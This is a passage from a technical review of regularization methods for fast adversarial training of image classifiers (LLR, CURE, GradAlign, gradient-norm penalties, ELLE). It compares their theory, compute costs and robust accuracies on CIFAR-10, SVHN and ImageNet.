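Qin and colleagues approached the problem from the attack's side. They wanted adversarial training with fewer PGD steps, and had found that one or two steps left the loss extremely nonlinear around the training images. Their penalty rests on the inequality given earlier, which is their Proposition 4.1. It limits the change in loss at any δ in the box to |gᵀδ| + γ(ε, x), where γ is the largest linearization error in the box. LLR turns that limit into an objective:

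ℓ(x) + λ · γ(ε, x) + μ · |gᵀδ*|

where δ* is the point in the box with the greatest linearization error. The λ term makes the loss linear and the μ term makes it flat. One detail weakens the link to the proposition. The inequality holds at every δ, so a bound on the worst case needs the largest value of |gᵀδ|, which is ε·Σ|gᵢ|. LLR penalizes the value at δ* only, and this can be much smaller.

The μ term may look indispensable, since a steep linear loss has γ = 0. Qin and colleagues showed that cross-entropy restricts that possibility. They replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation whose curvature comes from cross-entropy alone, treating the logits as linear in the input, and derived

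|gᵀδ| ≤ √[ (2/p) · (γ + e) ]

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class and e is the error of the approximation. If p = 0.9, γ = 0.1 and e is negligible, the linear part cannot exceed about 0.47. Cross-entropy bends upwards wherever the logits change, so a steep loss cannot also be very linear unless the network is badly wrong about the image.

The λ term alone was nearly enough on CIFAR-10, where dropping the μ term lowered robust accuracy from 51.13% to 49.38%. On ImageNet, dropping the μ term caused a larger fall, from 47.00% to 41.30%.

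### The inner search and its cost

One LLR training step runs as follows:

1. Compute the loss and the input gradient g at the clean images.
2. Draw a starting perturbation δ uniformly from the box.
3. Take M steps that increase the linearization error at δ, clipping δ back into the box after each step.
4. Compute the objective at the final δ, which stands in for δ*, and update the weights.

The search in step 3 is where the cost lies. The gradient of the linearization error with respect to δ is, up to its sign,

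∇ₓℓ(x + δ) − g

Here g stays fixed, but ∇ₓℓ(x + δ) changes with δ, so every step needs a new forward and backward pass, as in PGD. The search starts from a random δ because the two gradients are equal at δ = 0, which would leave it no direction to follow.

With the same number of steps, LLR takes more compute than adversarial training because step 4 needs double backpropagation to differentiate g with respect to the weights. LLR can therefore save compute only by using fewer steps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion judged its overall compute comparable to that of PGD training, and used a random point in GradAlign to avoid LLR's search.

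Qin and colleagues tested LLR with one and two search steps on CIFAR-10, with μ set to zero. Robust accuracy was 1.60% with one step and 44.50% with two, while ordinary adversarial training gave 0.00% with either number of steps. After two-step LLR training, the linearization error on test images was similar to that of a network adversarially trained with 20 steps. LLR can work with two search steps but not with one, so it is not a single-step method.

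### LLR's results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The main CIFAR-10 models used 10 steps for Wide ResNet-28-8 and 15 for the deeper Wide ResNet-40-8, rather than two. Qin and colleagues retrained the competing methods, all with softplus activations and the same learning-rate schedule. TRADES, a 2019 method, penalizes the difference between a network's predictions on clean and perturbed images. Both attacks in the table used 200 steps and 20 random restarts. The untargeted attack raises the strongest wrong logit above the correct one. MultiTargeted targets each wrong class in turn, and an image counts as robust only if it survives every attempt.

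| Wide ResNet-28-8, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Clean | Untargeted | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| LLR, 10 steps | 86.83% | 52.99% | 51.13% |
| LLR, 2 steps, μ = 0 | 90.46% | 46.47% | 44.50% |

LLR leads only under the MultiTargeted attack, in the last column. Adversarial training is a point ahead under the untargeted attack, but it loses 5 points when the attack changes to MultiTargeted, while LLR loses 2. Qin and colleagues suspected that some gradient masking survives in ordinary adversarial training and that LLR removes it by making the loss linear. The two-step model had unusually high clean accuracy but was less robust than full adversarial training.

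On the deeper network, LLR reached 52.81% accuracy under MultiTargeted, about the same as the 52.58% that the LLR paper measured for the published TRADES model. That matched the state of the art in 2019. The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, reaches 73.71% under AutoAttack. It is a far larger network, adversarially trained with 300 million synthetic images.

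LLR's claimed fivefold speed-up over adversarial training comes from ImageNet experiments. At ε = 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained with two-step LLR reached 72.70% clean and 47.00% robust accuracy on the first 1,000 test images, while adversarial training with 30 PGD steps reached 69.20% and 39.70%. On 128 TPUv3 cores, LLR took 7 hours and adversarial training took 36.

That factor depends heavily on the 30-step baseline. By a rough count, an LLR step with M = 2 takes about 5 units and PGD-30 takes 31, in line with the measured times, but PGD-4 also takes 5. In the LLR paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training reached 45.91% with 4 steps and 46.14% with 16, so the 12 extra steps added only 0.23 percentage points. The paper argues that ImageNet needs many steps to avoid gradient masking but reports no ImageNet run with a short attack.

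At a radius of 16/255, LLR needed ten search steps and lost its advantage over adversarial training. Its robust accuracy was 6.10% and its clean accuracy 51.20%, compared with 6.30% and 64.10% for adversarial training. Many perturbed images at this radius visibly contained parts of other objects, and Qin and colleagues questioned whether robustness to such large changes is a sensible target.

### How the published figures compare with later ones

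Results from a method's own paper call for some caution. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, re-tested a large set of defenses and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases. CURE also did worse on re-testing. Its published model kept 37.57% robust accuracy when Qin and colleagues attacked it with MultiTargeted, compared with the 41.4% originally reported for a wide network under PGD-20.

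Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 2020 comparison at ε = 8/255 lists robust accuracies of 36.30% for CURE and 44.50% for two-step LLR. They took these figures from the original papers, so the attacks and networks differ from those in the rest of their table.

CURE's published robust accuracy is 9 points below the 45.10% that FGSM training with a random start reached on nearly the same architecture. CURE was tested on a ResNet-18 under PGD-20 with a single start, and the FGSM-trained model under the stronger PGD-50-10. The stronger attack could only lower CURE's figure, so the gap is, if anything, an underestimate. The gap applies to CURE as published, though. With the same penalty, the retrained version in the table above gained about 8 points over the published model from a better recipe and softplus activations.

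Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared LLR's 44.50% accuracy under MultiTargeted with 47.58% for FGSM plus GradAlign and 48.43% for PGD-2, both measured on the smaller ResNet-18 under PGD-50-10. They called the gap of 3 to 4 points significant because accuracy under MultiTargeted is usually only about a point lower than under PGD with restarts. For this LLR model, however, it was 2 points lower than under the untargeted attack. The untargeted accuracy of 46.47% is more comparable to the PGD-50-10 results and narrows the gap to between 1 and 2 points. Under AutoAttack, FGSM plus GradAlign reached 44.54%, nearly the same as LLR's accuracy under MultiTargeted. These figures do not show that two-step LLR is clearly worse, but they provide no evidence that it is better than well-tuned PGD-2, even with a larger network.

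PGD-2 is also the baseline that collapsed to 0.00% in Qin and colleagues' experiments. Andriushchenko and Flammarion credited their success with PGD-2 to a cyclical learning rate, plain sign-gradient steps instead of the Adam optimizer, and a step size of ε/2 with no random start. Much of LLR's apparent advantage at two steps came from comparing it with a badly tuned baseline.

### Penalizing the gradient norm alone on ImageNet

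A linear loss can only rise by ε·Σ|gᵢ| inside the box. If a network is already close to linear, it might therefore be enough to penalize the size of the gradient and leave curvature alone. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested this on ImageNet with the objective

0.8 · ℓ(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · Σ|gᵢ|

where σ = 0.225 converts ε into the units of the normalized input. The second term is the first-order rise in loss that FGSM aims for. In terms of Proposition 4.1, it penalizes the largest possible value of the linear part and ignores the linearization error.

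They took a normally trained Swin-B, a vision transformer, and trained it for 100 more epochs. At ε = 4/255, the gradient-norm model reached 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 56.16% for adversarial training with PGD-3 (56.12% in another table in the paper) and 0.00% for normal training. Its clean accuracy was slightly higher than that of PGD-3 training, at 77.78% against 77.20%. Raising the penalty weight from 1.2 to 1.4 increased robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

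The gap to adversarial training was 0.42 points at 1/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and about 4.5 at 4/255. The gap would be expected to widen like this if the neglected linearization error grows with distance. However, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues noted that they had trained the comparison model at 4/255, and that a model trained for a smaller radius might have had a larger lead at that radius.

On eight V100 GPUs, a batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, 2.94 with PGD-3 and 0.75 with normal training, so training with the penalty took 63% as long as PGD-3. Counting forward and backward passes separately, they put the penalty at five passes and PGD-3 at eight. FGSM training would need four. They reported no FGSM baseline for Swin-B, so they measured a saving only over three-step training. Their PGD-3 model was also strong, which makes it harder to argue that ImageNet training needs 30 steps, the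 baseline for LLR's speed-up.

The result depends on smooth activation functions. In a controlled test on ResNet-50, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced ReLU with GeLU or SiLU, two smooth functions of similar shape, and trained every version with the same recipe:

| ResNet-50, ImageNet, AutoAttack at 4/255 | ReLU | GeLU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-norm penalty | 6.82% | 30.00% | 30.58% |
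| Adversarial training, PGD-3 | 31.60% | 32.64% | 33.40% |

With ReLU, the penalty also reduced clean accuracy to 16.94%. The input gradient of a ReLU network jumps at every kink, so the penalty is not a smooth function of the weights, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce it. Double backpropagation adjusts the slopes of the linear pieces but provides no information about where the kinks lie. Adversarial training needs only the loss at the perturbed image, and its robust accuracy varied by less than 2 percentage points with the choice of activation.

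## GradAlign: penalizing misaligned gradients

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign in 2020. It adds a penalty to otherwise unchanged FGSM training, whereas CURE and LLR replace adversarial training. The penalty keeps the input gradient pointing in nearly the same direction across the perturbation box, so that a single gradient step still finds a strong attack.

### One training step

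For each batch of images, one weight update runs as follows:

1. Compute the input gradient at the clean image, a = ∇ₓℓ(x).
2. Form the FGSM example x + ε·sign(a) and clip its pixel values to the valid range from 0 to 1.
3. Draw a noise vector η with every entry uniform between −ε and ε, and compute a second gradient, b = ∇ₓℓ(x + η).
4. Compute the objective ℓ(x + ε·sign(a)) + λ·[1 − cos(a, b)] and average it over the batch.
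5. Differentiate the objective with respect to the weights, holding the FGSM perturbation constant, and update the weights.

Only the penalty uses the noise. The FGSM step starts from the clean image, so the input gradient a at that image can be used for both the attack and the penalty. The penalty then requires only one more input gradient.

Most of the extra work is in step 5, because a and b both depend on the weights. Write u and v for a and b scaled to length 1, and c for their cosine. The derivative of the cosine with respect to a is

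(v − c·u) / ‖a‖

and the derivative with respect to b is the same expression with the roles swapped. The chain rule multiplies each by the mixed second derivatives ∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x at the corresponding point, which is the double backpropagation behind GradAlign's threefold slowdown. A programmer could drop one of the two terms by treating a or b as a constant. The penalty would still turn the other gradient towards the fixed one, and the software would have one less backward pass to record. The paper defines the penalty as a function of both gradients but does not specify whether the training code differentiates through both.

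The vector v − c·u is perpendicular to a, so the penalty pushes the gradient to turn but does not directly shrink it. The vector's length is the sine of the angle between the two gradients, so the push is strongest when they are perpendicular, falls to about a third of that at a cosine of 0.95, and vanishes when they are parallel.

### Why direction is enough for FGSM

Perfect gradient alignment is a weaker condition than local linearity, but it is enough to make FGSM exact. If the gradient at every point in the box is a positive multiple of the gradient at the image, then the derivative for each pixel value has the same sign throughout the box. Moving a pixel value in the direction of that sign never lowers the loss, so the FGSM corner is the true maximum, however much the gradient's length varies.

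For a linear classifier with two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other. The input gradient always lies along the same weight vector, but its length depends on m. If the FGSM step moves m from 2 to −1, the gradient becomes about six times longer. Linearization error, gradient difference and the mixture gap are all nonzero because of this growth, even though FGSM has found the worst perturbation. One minus the cosine is zero because the gradient's direction hasn't changed. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's paper singled out the idea that alignment is sufficient without full linearity, and wrote that it makes sense in hindsight.

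GradAlign ignores the length of the gradient, so it cannot produce robustness alone. A steep linear loss has perfect alignment and is still easy to attack. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion kept the penalty but computed the classification loss on clean images, the network did not become significantly more robust. Training on FGSM examples shrinks the gradient, because the loss at the FGSM example is ℓ(x) + ε·Σ|aᵢ| when the gradient is constant in the box. Alignment keeps this formula roughly correct throughout training.

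The argument holds only if gradients are aligned everywhere in the box, but GradAlign checks one random point per image at each update. The same NeurIPS reviewer asked whether random noise would be enough for high-dimensional inputs, where LLR's search could catch violations that a random draw misses. On CIFAR-10 the choice of point seems to matter little, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion also computed the second gradient at the FGSM example, and this version prevented the collapse too, with similar results. An ImageNet image at the usual resolution has about fifty times as many pixel values. Their ImageNet experiments could not show whether random points are enough at that size, because FGSM training did not collapse there even without the penalty.

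### Alignment at initialization and how training loses it

The four-filter network described earlier motivated the penalty. In that network, one noise-amplifying filter caused the collapse around epoch 6. From then on, the filter kept its direction, but its weights and outgoing weights grew much larger, unlike those of the other filters. The loss under PGD rose about tenfold while the loss under FGSM fell. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the collapse of a deep network to particular filters, so they penalized gradient misalignment directly.

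Their theory explains why FGSM training goes well at first. It covers a network with one convolutional layer, random Gaussian weights and zero biases, applied to image patches with entries uniform between 0 and 1. As the numbers of filters and patches grow without limit, the gradient alignment is at least

max{ 1 − √2 · √E[exp(−⟨w, z⟩²/ε²)], 0.5 }

where z is a patch, w is a filter scaled to length 1, ⟨w, z⟩ is the filter's response to the patch, and E averages over both.

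The bound of 0.5 follows from a symmetry argument. The weights leading out of the filters are random with mean zero, so the products between different filters average to zero. The cosine then reduces to the probability that a filter active on a clean patch is still active on the noisy copy. The noise is as likely to raise the filter's response as to lower it, so a response that starts above zero stays above zero at least half the time, for any radius.

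For small radii the other expression in the bound is much tighter. The noise switches off an active filter only if it cancels the filter's whole response. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded terms strays from its average, this is very unlikely when ε is small compared with the response. In this setting a random filter is equally likely to point in any direction, so the limiting alignment is exactly 1 − φ/π, where φ is the angle between the patch and its noisy copy. For patches of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours and ε = 10/255, φ is about 0.04 radians, which gives an alignment of about 0.99. The alignment of the trained four-filter network fell to about 0.1 after its collapse.

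Deep networks also start with high alignment, although the proof does not cover them. The ResNet-18 from the epoch-23 run began at 0.85. The alignment is therefore lost because of training, not the architecture, but the theory describes an untrained network and cannot predict when or why the loss happens. Another NeurIPS reviewer of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's paper asked why FGSM training learns a noise-sensitive filter, and the published paper does not answer this. GradAlign suppresses a symptom that always accompanied the collapse in their experiments, and the case for it rests mainly on whether suppressing that symptom prevents the collapse.

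### Results on CIFAR-10

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a PreAct ResNet-18, which applies normalization and activation before each convolution, for 30 epochs with five random seeds per method and no early stopping. They also compared against free adversarial training, a 2019 method that repeats each batch, here eight times, and updates the perturbation and the weights together on each repeat. Free adversarial training needed 96 epochs to get comparable results. All robust accuracies below are under PGD-50-10 at the training radius, with the standard deviation over seeds where it is informative.

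| Training method | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 84.32% | 45.10 ± 0.56% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| Free adversarial training | 77.92% | 45.90 ± 0.98% | 48.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58 ± 0.24% | 58.46% | 28.88 ± 0.70% |

At 8/255 the random start already prevents the collapse, and GradAlign raises robust accuracy by 2.5 points but lowers clean accuracy by 3.3 points. It helps most at 16/255, where the other three methods end with no robustness. Its robust accuracy is still below that of PGD-10 training, by about 2.5 points at 8/255 and 4.4 at 16/255.

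At 16/255, the collapsed FGSM models have 15 points more clean accuracy than the GradAlign models. PGD-10 training also ends near 60% clean accuracy at this radius, so the gap doesn't count against the penalty. Robustness to perturbations this large lowers clean accuracy, and the collapsed models avoid that loss because they are no longer robust.

Early stopping takes less computation than GradAlign, and one of the NeurIPS reviewers said they would choose it over a penalty that needs double backpropagation. But it gives lower accuracy at 16/255, as it did at 8/255. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion stopped FGSM with a random start early at 16/255, it reached 22.24% robust accuracy, 6.6 points below GradAlign with its final weights.

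Andriushchenko and Flammarion also ran AutoAttack to check for gradient masking. At 8/255, GradAlign still had higher robust accuracy than the random start, 44.54% against 42.80%, but its lead shrank from 2.5 points to 1.7. Accuracy normally drops by two or three points under AutoAttack at this radius.

At 16/255, AutoAttack lowered GradAlign's robust accuracy from 28.88% to 20.56%, a relative drop of more than a quarter, compared with about 6% at 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe this as the same tendency, despite the difference in size. The larger drop could be a sign of gradient masking, but it could also arise because AutoAttack maximizes losses other than cross-entropy, which may work better against the unconfident networks that training at a large radius produces. The paper has no AutoAttack result for PGD-10 training at 16/255, so it is unclear whether the multi-step model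 would lose as much.

### Results on SVHN

SVHN's house-number images are easier to classify than CIFAR-10 photographs, but FGSM training on them is more fragile. The methods perform about equally only up to a radius of 4/255, compared with 6/255 on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained for 15 epochs (45 for free adversarial training) and raised the radius gradually from 0 over the first five, because the network could otherwise end up predicting the same digit for every image. On SVHN, such constant predictions give 18.50% accuracy, both clean and under attack.

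| Training method | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 12/255 | Robust, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.40% | 0.04% | 88.74% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 95.38% | 0.00% | 94.70% | 0.00% |
| Free adversarial training | 75.34 ± 28.4% | 43.16 ± 12.3% | 18.50% | 18.50% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 92.36% | 42.08 ± 0.25% | 88.54% | 24.04 ± 0.31% |

The random start prevents the collapse at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 but fails completely at the same radius on SVHN. GradAlign avoids the collapse on SVHN at both 8/255 and 12/255, with very little variation between seeds. However, its robust accuracy at 12/255 is only 5.5 points above that of a constant classifier, and at 8/255 it is 5 points below PGD-2 and 10 below PGD-10. This gap to multi-step training is wider than on CIFAR-10.

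At 8/255, free adversarial training has slightly higher average robust accuracy than GradAlign, but its results vary enormously across the five runs. The means and standard deviations almost exactly match what would result if one run had become a constant classifier and the other four had averaged about 90% clean and 49% robust accuracy. If so, free adversarial training beat GradAlign by about 7 points on average in the four runs that worked, and GradAlign's advantage at this radius was reliability. At 12/255, all five free runs became constant classifiers.

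### Whether the penalty over-constrains the network

GradAlign's noise points in random directions, so the penalty constrains the gradient in parts of the box that the FGSM attack never reaches. Teymourian and colleagues object that this over-constrains the model and lowers clean accuracy.

That claim is best tested where there is no collapse to prevent, because any loss of accuracy there can be attributed to the penalty. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran such a test by adding GradAlign to PGD-2 training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Clean accuracy fell from 82.15% to 81.16% and robust accuracy from 48.43% to 47.76%. The drop in clean accuracy is about twice the standard deviation between seeds, and the drop in robust accuracy is within one standard deviation. On SVHN at the same radius, both changes were under 0.3 points. The objection is therefore right about the direction of the effect, but the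 penalty lowered clean accuracy by only about one point at the weights they used.

Something else, probably the random start's shorter perturbations, therefore explains most of the 3.3-point difference in clean accuracy between GradAlign and the random start. Adding GradAlign to PGD-2 training, which was unstable at 16/255, raised average robust accuracy from 9.92% to 29.80%, so the penalty can also stabilize training with short multi-step attacks.

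### Other penalties added to FGSM training

After the collapse, the input gradient changes drastically within the box, so any penalty that keeps the gradient more stable might prevent the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by replacing GradAlign with each of two older penalties, while still using FGSM examples in the classification loss. The first penalty was the squared Euclidean length of the gradient, ‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖², and the second was a version of CURE, the squared difference between the gradients at the image and at the FGSM example. The results below are for CIFAR-10, with five seeds and the PGD-50-10 attack.

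| Penalty added to FGSM | λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ε = 8/255** | | | |
| Gradient norm | 1,000 | 77.47% | 46.69 ± 1.27% |
| CURE | 700 | 80.20% | 47.25 ± 0.21% |
| GradAlign | 0.2 | 81.00% | 47.58 ± 0.24% |
| **ε = 16/255** | | | |
| Gradient norm | 2,000 | 56.44% | 13.64 ± 11.2% |
| CURE | 20,000 | 62.39% | 25.38 ± 0.29% |
| GradAlign | 2.0 | 58.46% | 28.88 ± 0.70% |

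At 8/255, all three penalties prevent the collapse. CURE and GradAlign differ by a third of a point in robust accuracy, which is too little to choose between them. The gradient-norm penalty gives 3.5 points lower clean accuracy than GradAlign, probably because FGSM training already shrinks the gradient and the penalty shrinks it further.

The penalties give different results at 16/255, where the gradient-norm penalty becomes unreliable. Its mean and spread are consistent with two of the five runs collapsing to 0% and the other three reaching about 23%. The network uses ReLU activations, which may be part of the cause, as they were when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a gradient-norm penalty on ImageNet.

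CURE did not collapse at 16/255. Its robust accuracy was 3.5 points lower than GradAlign's and its clean accuracy was 3.9 points higher, so someone who cares about ordinary images could reasonably prefer CURE. PGD-10 training had a better balance than either, with 60.28% clean and 33.24% robust accuracy.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute GradAlign's higher robust accuracy to its invariance to gradient length. The evidence is indirect but reasonable. The two differences between GradAlign and their version of CURE are that GradAlign uses a random second point and ignores gradient length. Replacing the random point with the FGSM example made no substantial difference, which leaves length invariance as the main candidate explanation.

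There are at least three ways in which length could matter more at a larger radius:

- CURE can fall without any gain in alignment if the network becomes less confident and its gradients shrink.
- Part of CURE's penalty falls on changes in length that do FGSM no harm, as in the linear classifier above. A longer step changes the length more, so this part grows with the radius and competes with the part that keeps the directions together.
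- The length of the cross-entropy gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability that the network gives to wrong classes. Images that the network classifies confidently therefore contribute almost nothing to CURE, while they count as much as any other image in GradAlign.

No experiment in the paper separates these explanations. The AutoAttack accuracies would also help, because AutoAttack lowered GradAlign's accuracy by 8 points at this radius and the accuracy gap between the penalties is only 3.5 points.

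Between radii of 8/255 and 16/255, the best λ rose by a factor of almost 30 for CURE and 10 for GradAlign. CURE probably needed the larger weight because networks trained at a larger radius have much smaller gradients, and its penalty depends on their squared length. If the loss surface stayed the same, a smaller weight would be expected, since doubling the step length would roughly quadruple the squared gradient difference.

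### Choosing the regularization strength

On CIFAR-10 Andriushchenko and Flammarion used λ = 0.2 at 8/255 and λ = 2 at 16/255. For the other radii they interpolated on a logarithmic scale, which amounts to

λ = 0.2 · 10^((r − 8)/8)

for a radius of r/255. A straight line through the same two points would have given negative weights at small radii. On SVHN the corresponding weights were 2.5 and 4, so at 8/255 the weight was more than twelve times as large as on CIFAR-10. Anyone applying GradAlign to a new dataset has to search again.

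At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, GradAlign works over a wide range of λ. With three seeds per value, every λ from 0.25 to 4 gave at least 26% robust accuracy, and the best, λ = 2, gave nearly 29%. Below this range, some or all of the runs collapse, so the average is either 0% or highly variable. Above it, robust accuracy declines slowly because the penalty starts to dominate the classification loss. A λ that is too large is therefore safer than one that is too small.

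Andriushchenko and Flammarion state in their appendix that they chose the regularization weights on the test sets rather than on held-out validation images, which makes the reported accuracies slightly optimistic. The effect is probably small, because robust accuracy changes little across the range of weights, and the interpolated weights also prevented the collapse at every radius between the two they tuned.

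Andriushchenko and Flammarion also trained with λ = 2 at radii well beyond the usual ones, lowering the maximum learning rate from 0.3 to 0.1. The runs at 24/255 reached 41.80% clean and 17.07% robust accuracy, and those at 32/255 reached 23.07% and 12.93%. None of the runs showed signs of catastrophic overfitting, but the networks at 32/255 had learned very little, since a constant classifier would score 10%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion treat these radii as a sanity check with no practical interest. Abad Rocamora and colleagues got a constant classifier from GradAlign at 26/255 under a strong penalty, which shows that the range of λ that prevents catastrophic overfitting without also preventing learning is narrow at such radii.

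### Long training and robust overfitting

Thirty epochs may be too few to show whether GradAlign prevents catastrophic overfitting or only delays it, as the random start does. To check this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained FGSM with GradAlign at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 for 30, 50, 100, 150 and 250 epochs, with three seeds each. They report no catastrophic overfitting for up to 200 epochs of training, but do not comment separately on the 250-epoch runs in the text.

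Longer training did slightly lower robust accuracy on the test set, while clean accuracy improved slightly. This slow decline in robust accuracy is robust overfitting, which Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter described in 2020. In robust overfitting, the network resists attacks on its training images better than attacks on test images, and the gap widens as training continues. Catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, destroys robustness on both sets.

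GradAlign addresses only how closely the single gradient step approximates the worst perturbation of each training image. It keeps the two close, so the network learns to resist attacks on those images, but the penalty does not ensure that this resistance carries over to images outside the training set. Multi-step adversarial training has the same weakness despite its stronger attack, so solving the inner maximization more accurately does not fix it.

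Early stopping is therefore still useful with GradAlign, although missing the best epoch now reduces robust accuracy only slightly. Most of this difference doesn't appear with short schedules, because a learning rate that falls to zero by epoch 30 ends training before much robust overfitting develops.

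## ELLE: measuring linearity from loss values alone

The GradAlign, CURE and LLR penalties all contain an input gradient, so training on them needs double backpropagation. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) found that with a simpler penalty on the size of the input gradient, each batch took slightly more than twice as long. ELLE avoids double backpropagation because its penalty uses only loss values, which a forward pass provides. The idea of replacing a gradient penalty with differences of loss values is older than ELLE.

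### Estimating a gradient norm from two loss values

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, wanted to penalize the squared length of the input gradient on networks too large for double backpropagation. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) had already suggested estimating that length with a finite difference. The estimate works because the slope of the loss along its own gradient equals the gradient's length. If d is the gradient scaled to length 1 and h is a small step, then

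‖∇ℓ(x)‖² ≈ [ (ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h ]²

One ordinary backward pass gives d. The software then treats d as a constant, computes the two losses, and differentiates the right-hand side with respect to the weights in a second ordinary backward pass. Treating d as a constant introduces almost no error, because d is the direction of steepest slope, and a small change to d barely changes the slope along d. For attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, Finlay and Oberman set d to the sign of the gradient divided by √N, where N is the number of pixel values. The estimate is then proportional to Σ|gᵢ|, which determines, to first order, how much FGSM raises the loss.

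To second order, the difference quotient is about ‖g‖ + ½h·dᵀHd, so the error comes from curvature and shrinks in proportion to h when the loss is smooth. For a general loss, Finlay and Oberman bound the error by ω(h)/h, where ω(h) is the most by which the loss can exceed its first-order prediction within distance h of any image. They scale d to length 1 because a long gradient would otherwise produce a long step and a large error.

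Finlay and Oberman also argue that the error is useful, since shrinking the difference quotient shrinks ω(h) along with the gradient. This is true when the loss bends upwards. When it bends downwards, the error term is negative and cancels part of the slope. For the loss change t − 2t² used earlier, the loss is the same at both ends of a step of h = ½, so the penalty is zero even though the slope at the image is 1. They used h = 0.01, which is short enough to avoid this. But on CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, that step moves each value by only about 0.05/255, so the penalty measures very little of the curvature at the distance of an attack.

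The finite difference was roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation on CIFAR-10 networks and about 10% faster on smaller MNIST networks. A ResNeXt-34 took 5.15 hours to train with the penalty, compared with 12.10 hours for PGD-7 training at 8/255 and 2.06 hours for normal training. Its clean accuracy was 90.98%, 7 points higher than the PGD-7 model's. At 8/255, its accuracy under the strongest of four attacks was 41.31%, compared with 53.98% for PGD-7. Finlay and Oberman describe the gap to adversarial training as about 5 points, but that matches only their comparison with a model trained at 2/255.

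Two loss values measure how steep the loss is, which is not what causes FGSM to fail. Detecting a bend takes a third value.

GradAlign cannot simply be rewritten in terms of loss differences. Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculated that estimating its two gradients one pixel value at a time would take 6,146 loss evaluations per CIFAR-10 image and 497,666 per ImageNet image. Estimating them along random directions takes only four, but the cosine then depends on the loss values only through a sign. The derivative of a sign is zero almost everywhere, so the penalty would provide no gradient for updating the weights.

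### One ELLE training step

ELLE adds its penalty to ordinary FGSM training. For each batch:

1. Compute the FGSM example x + ε·sign(∇ₓℓ(x)).
2. Draw two random points a and b from the box and a random weight α, and square the mixture gap described earlier, ℓ(c) − (1 − α)ℓ(a) − αℓ(b), where c = (1 − α)a + αb.
3. Update the weights to reduce the loss at the FGSM example plus λ times the squared gap.

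The derivative of the squared gap with respect to the weights is

2 · gap · [ ∇θℓ(c) − (1 − α)∇θℓ(a) − α∇θℓ(b) ]

Every term in the brackets is a weight gradient of the kind that normal training computes. The random points do not depend on the weights, and the penalty contains no input gradient, so the mixed second derivatives ∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x never appear. In the paper's timings, training took 6.29 minutes with ELLE, 5.06 with FGSM and 15.89 with GradAlign.

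The squared gap was at most a few ten-thousandths in the wide networks that Abad Rocamora and colleagues tracked at 8/255, which is why λ has to be in the thousands. With λ = 4,000, a squared gap of 0.0001 adds 0.4 to the training loss.

Like GradAlign's penalty, ELLE's does not limit how steep the loss is, so it cannot replace the attack. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained a network on clean SVHN images with the ELLE penalty and no FGSM examples. At 12/255, it reached 5.07% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 32.17% for full ELLE.

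### What the penalty measures

The earlier derivation gives a gap of about −½α(1 − α)·dᵀHd for a smooth loss, where d is now b − a. ELLE therefore samples the curvature along a random line through the box. For a quadratic loss, averaging the squared gap over a, b and α gives roughly

(ε⁴/270) · (S² + 2Q)

where S is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues and Q is the sum of their squares. Upward and downward curvature can cancel in S but not in Q, so on average the penalty is zero only if the curvature is zero too.

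Because of its ε⁴ factor, the penalty becomes 16 times as large when the radius doubles on the same loss surface, so a fixed λ regularizes more at larger radii. Abad Rocamora and colleagues could use one λ for every radius on a given dataset, whereas Andriushchenko and Flammarion raised GradAlign's λ tenfold between 8/255 and 16/255.

Using more than three points would give a more accurate estimate of the second derivative, and the ELLE paper derives a five-point version, but three were enough to prevent collapse in the experiments. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried ELLE-2p, which needs one fewer extra point because it reuses the FGSM example in place of b. It prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 with λ = 1,000 and 5,000, but it checks only line segments that end at the FGSM example. If the loss consists of two linear pieces that meet along a line through that example, the measured gap is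 zero because no such segment crosses from one piece into the other. In the paper's two-dimensional counterexample, the FGSM example is still the true maximum, so missing this nonlinearity does no harm.

### Choosing λ

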